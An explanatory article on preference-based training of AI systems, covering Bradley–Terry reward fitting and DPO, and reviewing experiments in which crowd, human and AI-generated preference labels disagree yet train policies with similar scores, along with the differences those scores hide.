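# When disagreeing preference labels still produce the same learned behavior

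## From preference labels to a trained policy

Developers train chatbots and many other AI systems partly on preference labels, which record which of two outputs a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or another AI model. Training turns many thousands of these labels into a policy, which is the trained system viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Judges often disagree, but more disagreement between two sets of labels does not always lead to a bigger difference between the resulting systems, as a small example shows.

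Suppose three judges rank three answers to a question. The first judge ranks them A, B, C, the second A, C, B, and the third B, A, C. Of the three possible pairs, the second judge disagrees with the first only on B against C, and the third disagrees with the first only on A against B. A system that gives the top-ranked answer would give A under the first or second judge's labels and B under the third's. The second and third judges disagree with the first by the same amount, but only the third judge's disagreement changes which answer is at the top.

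Real training takes a longer route from labels to behavior, and disagreement can vanish or grow at each step of it.

### Collecting the pairs

The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without showing them the task's reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. They could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, and the researchers then dropped the pair.

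With language models, the judge compares answers to a prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time. The researchers then split each ranking into all its pairs, six from four answers and 36 from nine, so the three-judge example is fairly close to practice.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a typical pair of answers in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. The judge preferred the longer answer. The label records only that preference, not whether the answer won for being more up to date, being longer or sounding careful, and another judge could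 give the same label for a different reason.

The strength of a preference mostly disappears too. Lambert's *Lecture 8* contrasts an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, which forces the judge to take a side, with five-point scales that allow a tie. In practice, almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The judge is now often a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that most of the popular public datasets for methods that train directly on preference pairs consist of a frontier model's judgments of other models' outputs, although the leading laboratories still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage.

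### Fitting a reward to the labels

A label compares two outputs, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each one. A reward function supplies it: a rule that gives every output a number, higher meaning better. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the assumption that the probability of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

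$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of winning. The chance is the same if the rewards are 102 and 101, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

Fitting a reward means choosing the numbers that make the observed labels most probable. Write $y_w$ for the answer that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The loss on one label is

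$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and training lowers its average over the dataset. With A one point ahead of B, a label in A's favor costs 0.31 and a label in B's favor costs 1.31. A label that contradicts the current rewards therefore pulls harder than one that confirms them.

The fitted function is the reward model. Engineers usually build it from a language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The same network scores answers to every prompt, so a label on one pair also changes the rewards of answers no judge has seen. The loss doesn't determine the zero point of the reward scale, so the InstructGPT team shifted the rewards to make answers written by the labelers average zero. When fitting their reward model, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, reasoning that people still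 make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other.

A 73% probability of preferring A to B may describe one judge who wavers, or a population in which 73% of judges firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat each label as a draw from such a population. They object that standard practice treats conflicting judgments as noise around a shared truth, when the conflict may reflect real differences in values. The objection has force because the loss is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the fit which one is correct.

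### Training the policy

Once the reward model exists, developers train the language model to produce outputs that score well on it. They do not let it chase the score freely. The standard target is the KL-regularized objective, which is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

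The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one samples outputs from the new policy $\pi$, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and averages. The larger the weight $\beta$, the closer the policy stays to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the less influence the reward has. The penalty is included because the reward model learned from a limited range of outputs and may score others inaccurately. Halpern and colleagues point out that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can shift a large amount of probability. A labeling error that has a small effect on the reward model can therefore have a large effect on the policy.

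For years the usual algorithm for this step was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter path, known as DPO, that trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. Their starting point is that the KL-regularized objective has a closed-form optimal policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

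$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

Bradley–Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

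At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of about 0.69, whichever answer was preferred. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest effect from pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so both probabilities can fall. Lambert notes that this often happens during DPO, with the rejected answer's probability falling further. The labels do not determine which other answers become more likely as a result.

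Preference training is also only one of the stages that follow a model's initial training on text. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, was trained on about a million instructions with example responses, then on about a million preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Leading models in 2026 go through many more rounds. A study of how changing the labels affects behavior has to keep the rest of the training fixed.

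### Measuring agreement and quality

When two sources label the same pairs, label agreement is the share of pairs on which they give the same preference. In the opening example, it is two thirds for both the second and third judges. For comparison, labelers in the InstructGPT paper agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Some of that agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it, with the formula that *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark paper on coding agents, sets out:

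$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is one half, an observed agreement of 73% gives a kappa of about 0.45.

Kappa is hard to interpret when one label dominates, because chance agreement $P_e$ then approaches 1 and a few disagreements over rare cases can bring kappa close to zero. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts who checked annotations that were nearly all correct agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) includes a milder case, with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. For this reason, some researchers report raw agreement next to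 kappa, as in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

None of those cases involved preferences between two outputs. For preferences, kappa depends on how the labels are written. Suppose each pair sets a strong model's answer against a weak model's. (The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 built pairs this way, choosing answers from a model with 32 billion parameters over answers from one with 0.6 billion.) Two judges each prefer the strong model's answer 95% of the time, and their exceptions are independent, so they agree on 90.5% of the pairs. If the labels are "strong" and "weak", chance agreement is also 90.5% and kappa is zero. If the same judgments are labeled "left" and "right" and the sides are shuffled, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81. Kappa also doesn't distinguish the second judge from the third in the opening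 example, since it is one third for both when the sides are shuffled.

A reward model's ranking accuracy is the share of labeled pairs that it orders as the labels do. Like label agreement, it depends on which pairs one picks. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only on-policy outputs (those sampled from the model being trained), whereas the standard benchmarks contain outputs from other sources. Benchmark accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on on-policy outputs.

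Two further measures apply to the policy itself. Win rate is how often judges prefer its outputs to another policy's, averaged over prompts and over the outputs each policy produces. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved that win rate, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, is the only evaluation that respects both the judges' preferences and how often the model gives each output. Ranking accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the second condition, because a model may almost never produce the answers in those pairs. A win rate means little unless the comparison policy is specified, and their result does not determine which policy to choose.

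Regret is how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. Take the first judge's view as the truth and give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A policy that gives the second judge's favorite has a regret of 0, and one that gives the third judge's favorite has a regret of 1. Regret therefore distinguishes the two judges, but computing it requires knowing the true reward. Researchers know the true reward in a video game or a simulation, but rarely in a conversation. In settings where it was known, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models of similar accuracy led to policies with noticeably different regret.

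### What counts as the same behavior

Two trained systems can behave "the same" in three senses, some much stricter than others. In the strictest sense, they give the same probability to every output, so they are interchangeable for any purpose, even one that depends on rare outputs that might appear once in a million conversations.

In a weaker sense, two policies behave the same if they share a top choice. One policy might give A 90% of the time, while another gives A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each. Both give A if they are set to return their most probable answer, but if they sample, as chatbots usually do, the second gives B or C 60% of the time. The opening example used this weaker sense and did not establish anything about the probabilities of B and C.

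The weakest sense in which two systems can behave the same is that they score equally on a test. Two systems can each win 60% of comparisons against the same opponent while one wins mainly on programming questions and the other mainly on medical ones, and they might not have a single answer in common. Experiments that train systems on disagreeing labels often establish only equal scores, because a score is easy to measure and the full set of probabilities over possible texts is far too large to compare. An equal score is useful to a developer who wants a cheaper source of labels, but it is weak evidence about safety, where the concern is often with outputs that the test did not sample.

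Even when judges agree, the trained policy can be bad. Two judges might give identical labels on every pair of answers A, B and C, while the policy learns during training to produce a fourth answer, D. The reward model will assign D a score even though neither judge has seen D. For any set of preference labels, we therefore need to ask both when disagreement between judges doesn't matter for the trained policy and when their agreement fails to protect against a bad one.

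## Experiments in which disagreeing labels trained comparable policies

In a few experiments, researchers trained one policy on each of two sets of labels for the same pairs, keeping everything else the same or nearly so. In most of them, the two policies scored similarly even though the labels disagreed on between a fifth and two fifths of the pairs. There are exceptions, and some policies with similar scores still had real differences.

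### Same pairs, different labels

In research on simulated robots, the labeler is usually a program that knows the task's true reward and prefers whichever clip earned more of it. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a program is a fair substitute for people. The robot was a simulated two-legged walker learning to stand, walk or run. For each pair of clips, 50 people read a description of the task and chose the first clip, the second, "equally preferred" or "cannot tell", and the majority vote became the label.

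Before any labels arrived, the walker spent 10,000 steps moving at random and exploring. It had no information about the task, so the first batch of clips was the same for all three tasks and both label sources. The researchers discarded 27 of the 200 pairs because the crowd could not judge them. They then fitted one reward model to the crowd's labels and another to the program's, trained a policy on each for 20,000 steps, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They scored each policy by its normalized return, which is the true reward it earned divided by the true reward earned by a policy trained directly on that reward for the same number of steps. A score of 1 means that the two policies earned the same true reward.

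The crowd's labels matched the program's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The two policies' scores differed by 0.12 for standing, 0.18 for walking and 0.05 for running, the task with the most disagreement. The policy trained on the crowd's labels scored higher on all three tasks, even though the program's labels and the score both came from the true reward.

The running result is weaker evidence than it looks. Running is the hardest of the three tasks, and even a policy with access to the true reward has probably learned little of it this early in training. If so, both scores (1.01 and 0.96) would be close to 1 whichever labels were used.

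Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of comparison for language models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, whose title refers to reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback. They took existing human labels for three tasks (summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in dialogue and giving harmless ones) and had the large version of PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, label the same pairs of responses. They then fitted a reward model to each set of labels and used each reward model to train a separate extra-small PaLM 2.

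On summaries, the AI labels matched the human ones 78% of the time. The researchers measured this only on pairs where the human had been confident, so agreement over the whole dataset was probably lower. Human evaluators preferred the AI-label policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the human-label policy's 73% of the time. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, each won half the time. Results were similar for helpful dialogue, though the labels agreed less often, about 69% of the time. The policies differed more on harmless dialogue, where the labels agreed 72% of the time but evaluators rated 88% of the AI-label policy's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-label policy.

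In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) labeled pairs of answers by model size alone. Each pair had one answer from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and one from a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion, and they always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. They then had GPT-4o, a far stronger model, label the same pairs, and it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. The researchers used DPO to train the same starting model on each set of labels. Its average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with the size rule and to 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels.

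| Study | Task | Label sources | Agreement | Scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | Stand | Crowd, program | 71% | 0.66, 0.54 (normalized return) |
| | Walk | Crowd, program | 75% | 0.87, 0.69 |
| | Run | Crowd, program | 58% | 1.01, 0.96 |
| Lee and colleagues | Summaries | AI, human | 78% | 71%, 73% (win rate over the starting model) |
| | Helpful dialogue | AI, human | 69% | 63%, 64% |
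| | Harmless dialogue | AI, human | 72% | 88%, 76% (harmless answers) |
| Geng and colleagues | General chat | Size rule, GPT-4o | 80.5% | 63.4, 62.9 (benchmark average) |

In these experiments, higher agreement between labels did not go with a smaller gap between the trained policies. Among the walker tasks, the one with the most agreement had the largest gap. Harmless dialogue had slightly more agreement than helpful dialogue but a far larger gap.

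The reward models in Lee and colleagues' experiment also differed more than the policies did. On held-out human labels, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on every task: 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpfulness and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness. The test favored that model, because its training labels came from the same source as the test labels. Still, the policies' win rates on helpfulness were almost equal, even though the reward models' accuracy differed by about eight points.

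### Why so much disagreement had so little effect

An agreement rate counts weak and strong disagreements alike, which partly explains why disagreeing labels can train comparable policies. In the first round of the walker experiment, the crowd often declared ties, while the program never did. A tie counts as a mismatch with either strict preference, although it only weakly contradicts them. In training, a tie counts as half a preference for each clip, which pulls their rewards together. The program's label pushes the rewards apart, even when two clips of a flailing walker differ only slightly in return. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the crowd's labels worked better at first because of these ties.

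Something similar probably happened when Lee and colleagues replaced the large labeler with the extra-small PaLM 2. Agreement with the human labels on summaries fell from 78% to 62.7%, but the resulting policy still beat the starting model 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% with the large labeler (p = 0.07). The small labeler had a strong position bias, choosing the same position again for 56% of the pairs when the two summaries were swapped. Lee and colleagues had allowed for this by asking in both orders and averaging the two answers, which turns a purely positional choice into a label near 50–50.

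The reward model learned from these graded labels, but the researchers rounded each one to a win or loss before computing the 62.7%. An average of 52% for the summary that the human rejected would count as a full disagreement. But if the reward model currently gives the two summaries equal rewards, that label pushes their rewards apart with only a twenty-fifth of the force of a 100% label. Many of the small model's errors may therefore have had almost no influence on training.

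The 22% disagreement between the large model and the human labelers was also not unusual by human standards. The summary labels came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project that trained its labelers carefully and kept in close touch with them, but labelers still agreed with one another only 72% of the time. On a subset of pairs, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with labelers 77% of the time. Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons, which suggests that careful discussion can resolve many disagreements.

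Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with poor agreement rates did not improve the reward model. Labels that workers gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than omitting them. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. They judged these choices by the reward model's accuracy and did not train a policy for each.

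Metcalf and colleagues did train the policies. From the first batch of walker clips, they selected the 100 pairs with the most agreement within the crowd, the 100 with the least, and 100 at random. The normalized returns were:

| Task | Random | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Run | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

Randomly selected pairs beat the most-agreed pairs by a wide margin for walking and a smaller one for standing, and the difference for running was within one standard deviation. The least-agreed pairs were worst on all three tasks, so agreement was somewhat informative. But the agreement score measures how far the votes are from an even split, so selecting on it favors pairs with an obvious winner. A reward model trained only on those pairs learns from few pairs that are nearly tied. The comparison probably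 understates the differences, because only 173 pairs were usable and the most-agreed and least-agreed sets shared 27 pairs.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

The size rule in the table also works because the larger model's answer is better on average, even though the rule mislabels pairs in which the smaller model's answer is better. Geng and colleagues propose that preference training depends mainly on the difference in quality between the two answers, which they call the delta. If so, training can work even when the chosen answer is worse than what the model already produces, as long as the rejected answer is worse still.

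One experiment counted the bold section headings in a model's answers. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, wrote an average of 5.9 per answer before training. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the number to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the number to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. With the labels reversed, the number fell to 1.1, and when both answers in each pair had three headings, it was 6.1. The labels in the main condition were perfectly consistent, but they determined only the direction of the change and not its size, so the model ended up far from either answer in the pairs.

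The same method worked at a realistic scale. The Tülu 3 preference data used 271,000 prompts, answers from models as large as 72 billion parameters, and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced everything else with the two small Qwen models and the size rule, which cut the computation for generating the data to about 6% of the original. GPT-4o rated their chosen answers 3.98 on average on a five-point scale, against 4.44 for the chosen answers in the original data. The trained models nonetheless averaged 63.4 and 63.0 on the benchmarks. This comparison changed the answers as well as the labels, whereas the relabeling experiment, with its scores of 63.4 and 62.9, changed only the labels.

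A simple mathematical model helps explain how noisy labels can give a useful training direction. In the model, a student and two teachers are linear classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution in many dimensions. The vectors $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the parameters of the better and worse teacher, each scaled to length 1. Training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's answer and less likely to give the worse teacher's. When the teachers give the same answer, these two effects cancel. The average update has the direction $u_c - u_r$.

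A teacher's accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the correct parameters $\theta^*$, so $u_c$ is closer in direction to $\theta^*$ than $u_r$ is, and the update always has a positive component toward $\theta^*$. The update also includes the teachers' errors, but when there are many dimensions, these are mostly unrelated to the student's own errors and do little harm at first.

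Geng and colleagues consider a student with 80% accuracy and two teachers with 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student, even though both teachers are less accurate than the student. The worse teacher is right on about 39% of the inputs where the teachers disagree, so about 39% of the labels that affect training are wrong. The proof covers only linear classifiers, and they note that training a language model is more complicated.

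Their experiments with language models also suggest why so many datasets produce the same score. They built 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Benchmark scores rose with the average quality difference between the paired answers until that difference reached about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, and then leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data and the cheap substitute are both past that point, where almost any dataset gives a similar average score, so one can't infer much about the labels from the average score.

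Training made the student worse, however, when the researchers paired the 72-billion-parameter model's answers with those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. The researchers suspect that this does the most damage when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behavior.

### Where the label source did matter

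The walker experiment continued for nine more rounds of labels, 100 pairs at a time, until step 190,000. Over that period the two label sources produced nearly identical returns: 0.59 with the crowd's labels and 0.60 with the program's for standing, 0.56 and 0.54 for walking, and 0.40 and 0.42 for running. Training then went on for another 310,000 steps without new labels, and the program-trained policies earned higher returns, averaging 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 on the three tasks, compared with 0.61, 0.80 and 0.53 for the crowd-trained ones.

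After the first round, each policy produced its own clips, so the two label sources no longer judged the same pairs. Metcalf and colleagues think that people become less useful as judges once the clips come close to the target behavior. Neither the crowd's internal agreement nor its agreement with the program predicted this problem. Internal agreement, measured by a version of kappa for many judges, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. For standing, agreement with the program was rising slightly in the last rounds, just before the largest gap appeared.

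The two label sources would have appeared equivalent if the experiment had ended at step 190,000. This timing suggests that long training against fixed reward models also contributed to the later difference. The reward models stopped changing once the labels stopped, and small errors in a reward model have more effect the longer a policy trains on it.

In a small test with language models, Lee and colleagues found that slightly better agreement went with a better policy. They had the same large model label the summaries twice, once with a brief instruction and once with detailed criteria and a request to reason first. The detailed prompt raised agreement with the human labels only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the brief prompt's policy 59% of the time, whereas the policies trained on human and AI labels had tied. The reward model for the detailed prompt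 was nonetheless less accurate, at 74.2% compared with 77.9% for the brief one. Because each prompt produced only one policy, luck in training could account for some of the difference, and the researchers call for more experiments before generalizing from the result.

Policies trained with the same judge can still differ. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues left out the reward model and had the judge, the extra-small PaLM 2, score each new summary from 1 to 10 during the policy's training. Evaluators preferred this policy's summaries 60% of the time over those of a policy trained with a reward model fitted to the same judge's preferences. The researchers attribute this to the reward model losing some of the judge's information and going out of date, because it learned from summaries written before the policy changed. This suggests that how judgments reach the policy can matter more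 than whether the judge is a human or an AI.

An average over many people can also hide a difference that matters to some of them. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied training on the preferences of many fictional people, each represented by a written profile. The "human" labels were the preferences that a published dataset assigns to these people. The AI labels were predictions of each person's preferences by Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The researchers then trained that model on the AI labels, the dataset's labels, or a mixture, and measured how well it predicted preferences on new pairs, both for the same people and for people it had not seen.

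Training on the dataset's labels gave better predictions than training on AI labels in all four collections of profiles. Replacing 20% of the AI labels recovered 75–86% of that improvement when the researchers used their own method to choose which labels to replace. The method picked comparisons where the AI label was probably wrong, giving extra weight to people whom the AI labels represented poorly and to a designated priority group. Replacing the same number of labels where the model was least certain recovered only 40–49%.

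The differences are small in absolute terms. Ding and colleagues' method led the best competing method by 0.30 to 0.52 percentage points, which was roughly a quarter of the improvement, so the total difference between AI and dataset labels was one or two points. The test was also better suited than a win rate to finding a difference, because it measured how well the policy had learned each person's preferences. Averaging a win rate over evaluators could have hidden such a difference entirely.

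### What a similar score leaves open

A small experiment can easily miss a difference. By the usual formula for independent samples, researchers would need roughly 8,000 comparisons per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the summary win rates of 71% and 73%. Lee and colleagues collected about 2,000 sets of answers across all their tasks and policies and had three people judge each set. The p-value of 0.07 in the result with the small labeler is also no reason to conclude that the two policies are equally good. It means that if they were, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time.

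Scores also shifted between evaluations. In Lee and colleagues' main result, a policy trained on labels from the detailed prompt beat the starting model 71% of the time. In their comparison of prompts, a policy trained on labels from the same prompt won 67% of the time. This four-point shift is larger than the difference in win rate between human and AI labels in the main experiment.

Much of the success that the two label sources shared came from longer summaries. In the main experiment, summaries from the AI-label policy averaged 164 characters and those from the human-label policy 161, compared with 132 for the starting model. Lee and colleagues modeled how the ratio of lengths affects the chance of winning, then estimated win rates for summaries of equal length. The win rates fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, so more than half of each policy's advantage over an even split came from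 length. The small labeler's policy also had an adjusted win rate of 59%, the same as the large labeler's. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that length explained about a third of their larger preference-trained model's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

Two sets of labels can disagree on many pairs and still both favor longer answers. If evaluators also favor longer answers, the resulting policies will have similar win rates even if they differ in accuracy or coverage. Correcting for length lowered the AI-label policy's head-to-head win rate against the human-label policy from 50% to 47%, which is not a clear gap. The correction is approximate because it relies on the statistical model having captured how length affects evaluators' preferences.

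How Lee and colleagues chose the final policies may have made them more alike. For each training run, they took four promising versions of the policy, had a language model compare their outputs with the starting model's, and looked at a dozen examples themselves before choosing one. An AI judge therefore had some influence on which version was chosen even when the policy was trained on human labels. This is a reasonable way to choose a policy, but it weakens the claim that the labels alone led to equally good policies.

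Policies with equal returns may still behave differently, in ways that a viewer would notice at a glance but the return doesn't measure. In an example from Metcalf and colleagues, the policy trained with the crowd's labels to walk is actually running, with both feet off the ground at once, and the policy trained to run may be walking. The policy trained to walk still averaged 0.80 on the true reward in the last stretch of training.

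The two policies made different mistakes. Lee and colleagues read their summaries and found that the human-label policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age that the post never mentioned. The AI-label policy was sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences, and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked that. They then had people rate 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and found no significant difference between the policies. With so few examples, occasional inventions could easily go unnoticed, and someone relying on the summaries would care much more about an invented fact than a run-on sentence.

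Average ranks can also hide differences between policies. Ding and colleagues asked 13 people to rank free-form answers from four policies by how well they suited a given profile. The policy trained with a well-chosen 20% of dataset labels had an average rank of 2.30, and the policy trained with only dataset labels had 2.31. But the policy with only dataset labels came first 38% of the time, compared with 27% for the other, so it must have done worse in the remaining rankings to end up with nearly the same average.

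The benchmark averages in Geng and colleagues' experiments also hide differences in particular skills. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a score of 62.4 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, while training on the size rule's labels for the same pairs gave 57.7. The size rule scored higher on a set of mathematics problems, 42.6 to 40.6. GPT-4o's labels also made answers about 200 characters longer on one benchmark, probably because GPT-4o favors longer answers when it judges.

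The largest difference hidden by the benchmark average was in safety. Geng and colleagues tested how well their models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The starting model scored 90.1. It scored 79.1 after training on the original Tülu 3 data and 74.7 after training on the Qwen pairs, although the Qwen pairs had given the slightly higher benchmark average. The researchers suspect that the trained model picked up this weakness from the larger Qwen model, which is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. The size rule always prefers the larger model's answer, so training on its labels reinforces that model's faults as well as its strengths.

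## How conflicting labels average out when a reward is fitted

Two judges can have the same view of which answers are better and still disagree on about a third of their labels. Suppose each picks the better answer 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 68% of pairs, made up of 64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong. But if each judged the same pair 11 times, with independent mistakes each time, each judge's majority would favor the better answer about 99% of the time.

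Developers usually collect only one label per pair, so the averaging has to happen across pairs, which is possible because a single network scores every answer. If thousands of pairs compare an accurate answer with one that contains an invented fact, and 80% of the labels favor the accurate one, training lowers the reward for invented facts, regardless of which labels were wrong. This works only if the mistakes are unrelated to the content of the answers. If judges' mistakes consistently favor longer answers, more labels make the reward for length more certain.

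### What random flips do to the reward

Suppose that a label favors A over B with probability $p$, and that someone then flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$. A label now favors A if it originally did so and escaped the flip, or if it originally favored B and the flip reversed it. The new probability is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon.$$

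Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

If each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, the preferred response's lead over an even split is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, so the same response stays preferred as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.68 and one of 0.95 becomes 0.77.

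Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39 and a 95% preference to a gap of 2.94. Flipping a random 20% of the labels reduces the fitted gaps to 0.75 and 1.21, so the smaller gap keeps 54% of its size and the larger one only 41%. Even a unanimous preference drops to 80%, so the fitted gap for a directly compared pair cannot exceed 1.39.

This uneven shrinking can change the order of the answers. For example, judges might compare only three of the six pairs among four answers, with unlimited labels for each pair. A beats C 95% of the time, B beats D 80% of the time, and D beats C 80% of the time. Differences in reward add up from B to D to C, so B is 2.77 above C. A is 2.94 above C, so A is best. After 20% of the labels flip, A is only 1.21 above C, while B is 1.51 above C. The fitted reward now ranks B first, even though each compared pair still has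 the same winner.

The order is safe if judges compare all pairs equally often. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the fitted reward then depends only on each answer's average win rate against the answers in the dataset. Their version of the fit includes a small penalty, with weight $\lambda$, that keeps the rewards finite. For every answer $x$, the solution satisfies

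$$\text{observed average win rate of } x \;=\; \lambda\, r(x) + \text{average win rate of } x \text{ predicted by } r.$$

An answer with a higher reward has a larger right-hand side, so it must have a higher observed average. Random flips turn each average $w$ into $(1-2\varepsilon)w + \varepsilon$, which preserves their order. This guarantee doesn't cover real datasets, because they compare only a tiny, uneven selection of the possible pairs.

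Flips also increase the number of labels needed to detect a narrow preference, because they shrink the preferred answer's lead but leave the sampling error about the same. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, the number needed grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is about 3 at 20% flips, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy on the original labels held up until 30–40% of the training labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset.

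"Held" overstates the lower end of that range, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a reward model's peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 95% of it would leave about 66%, but keeping 79% would leave 55%, only slightly better than guessing.

As the flip rate rose, the probability that the reward models gave to the winning answer also moved toward one half, as the formula predicts. It moved fastest for two of the datasets, including Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. Shen and colleagues suspect that the Anthropic labels were noisier to begin with. Random errors compound because their factors $1-2\varepsilon$ multiply. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, flipping another 30% at random gives a total error rate of 38%.

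Experiments that trained policies found larger losses. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) used DPO to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, an open preference dataset. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and used a reward model to compare the resulting policies with DPO policies trained on the unflipped labels. The win rate of the policies trained on flipped labels fell from 45.9% at 10% flips to 34.5% at 30%.

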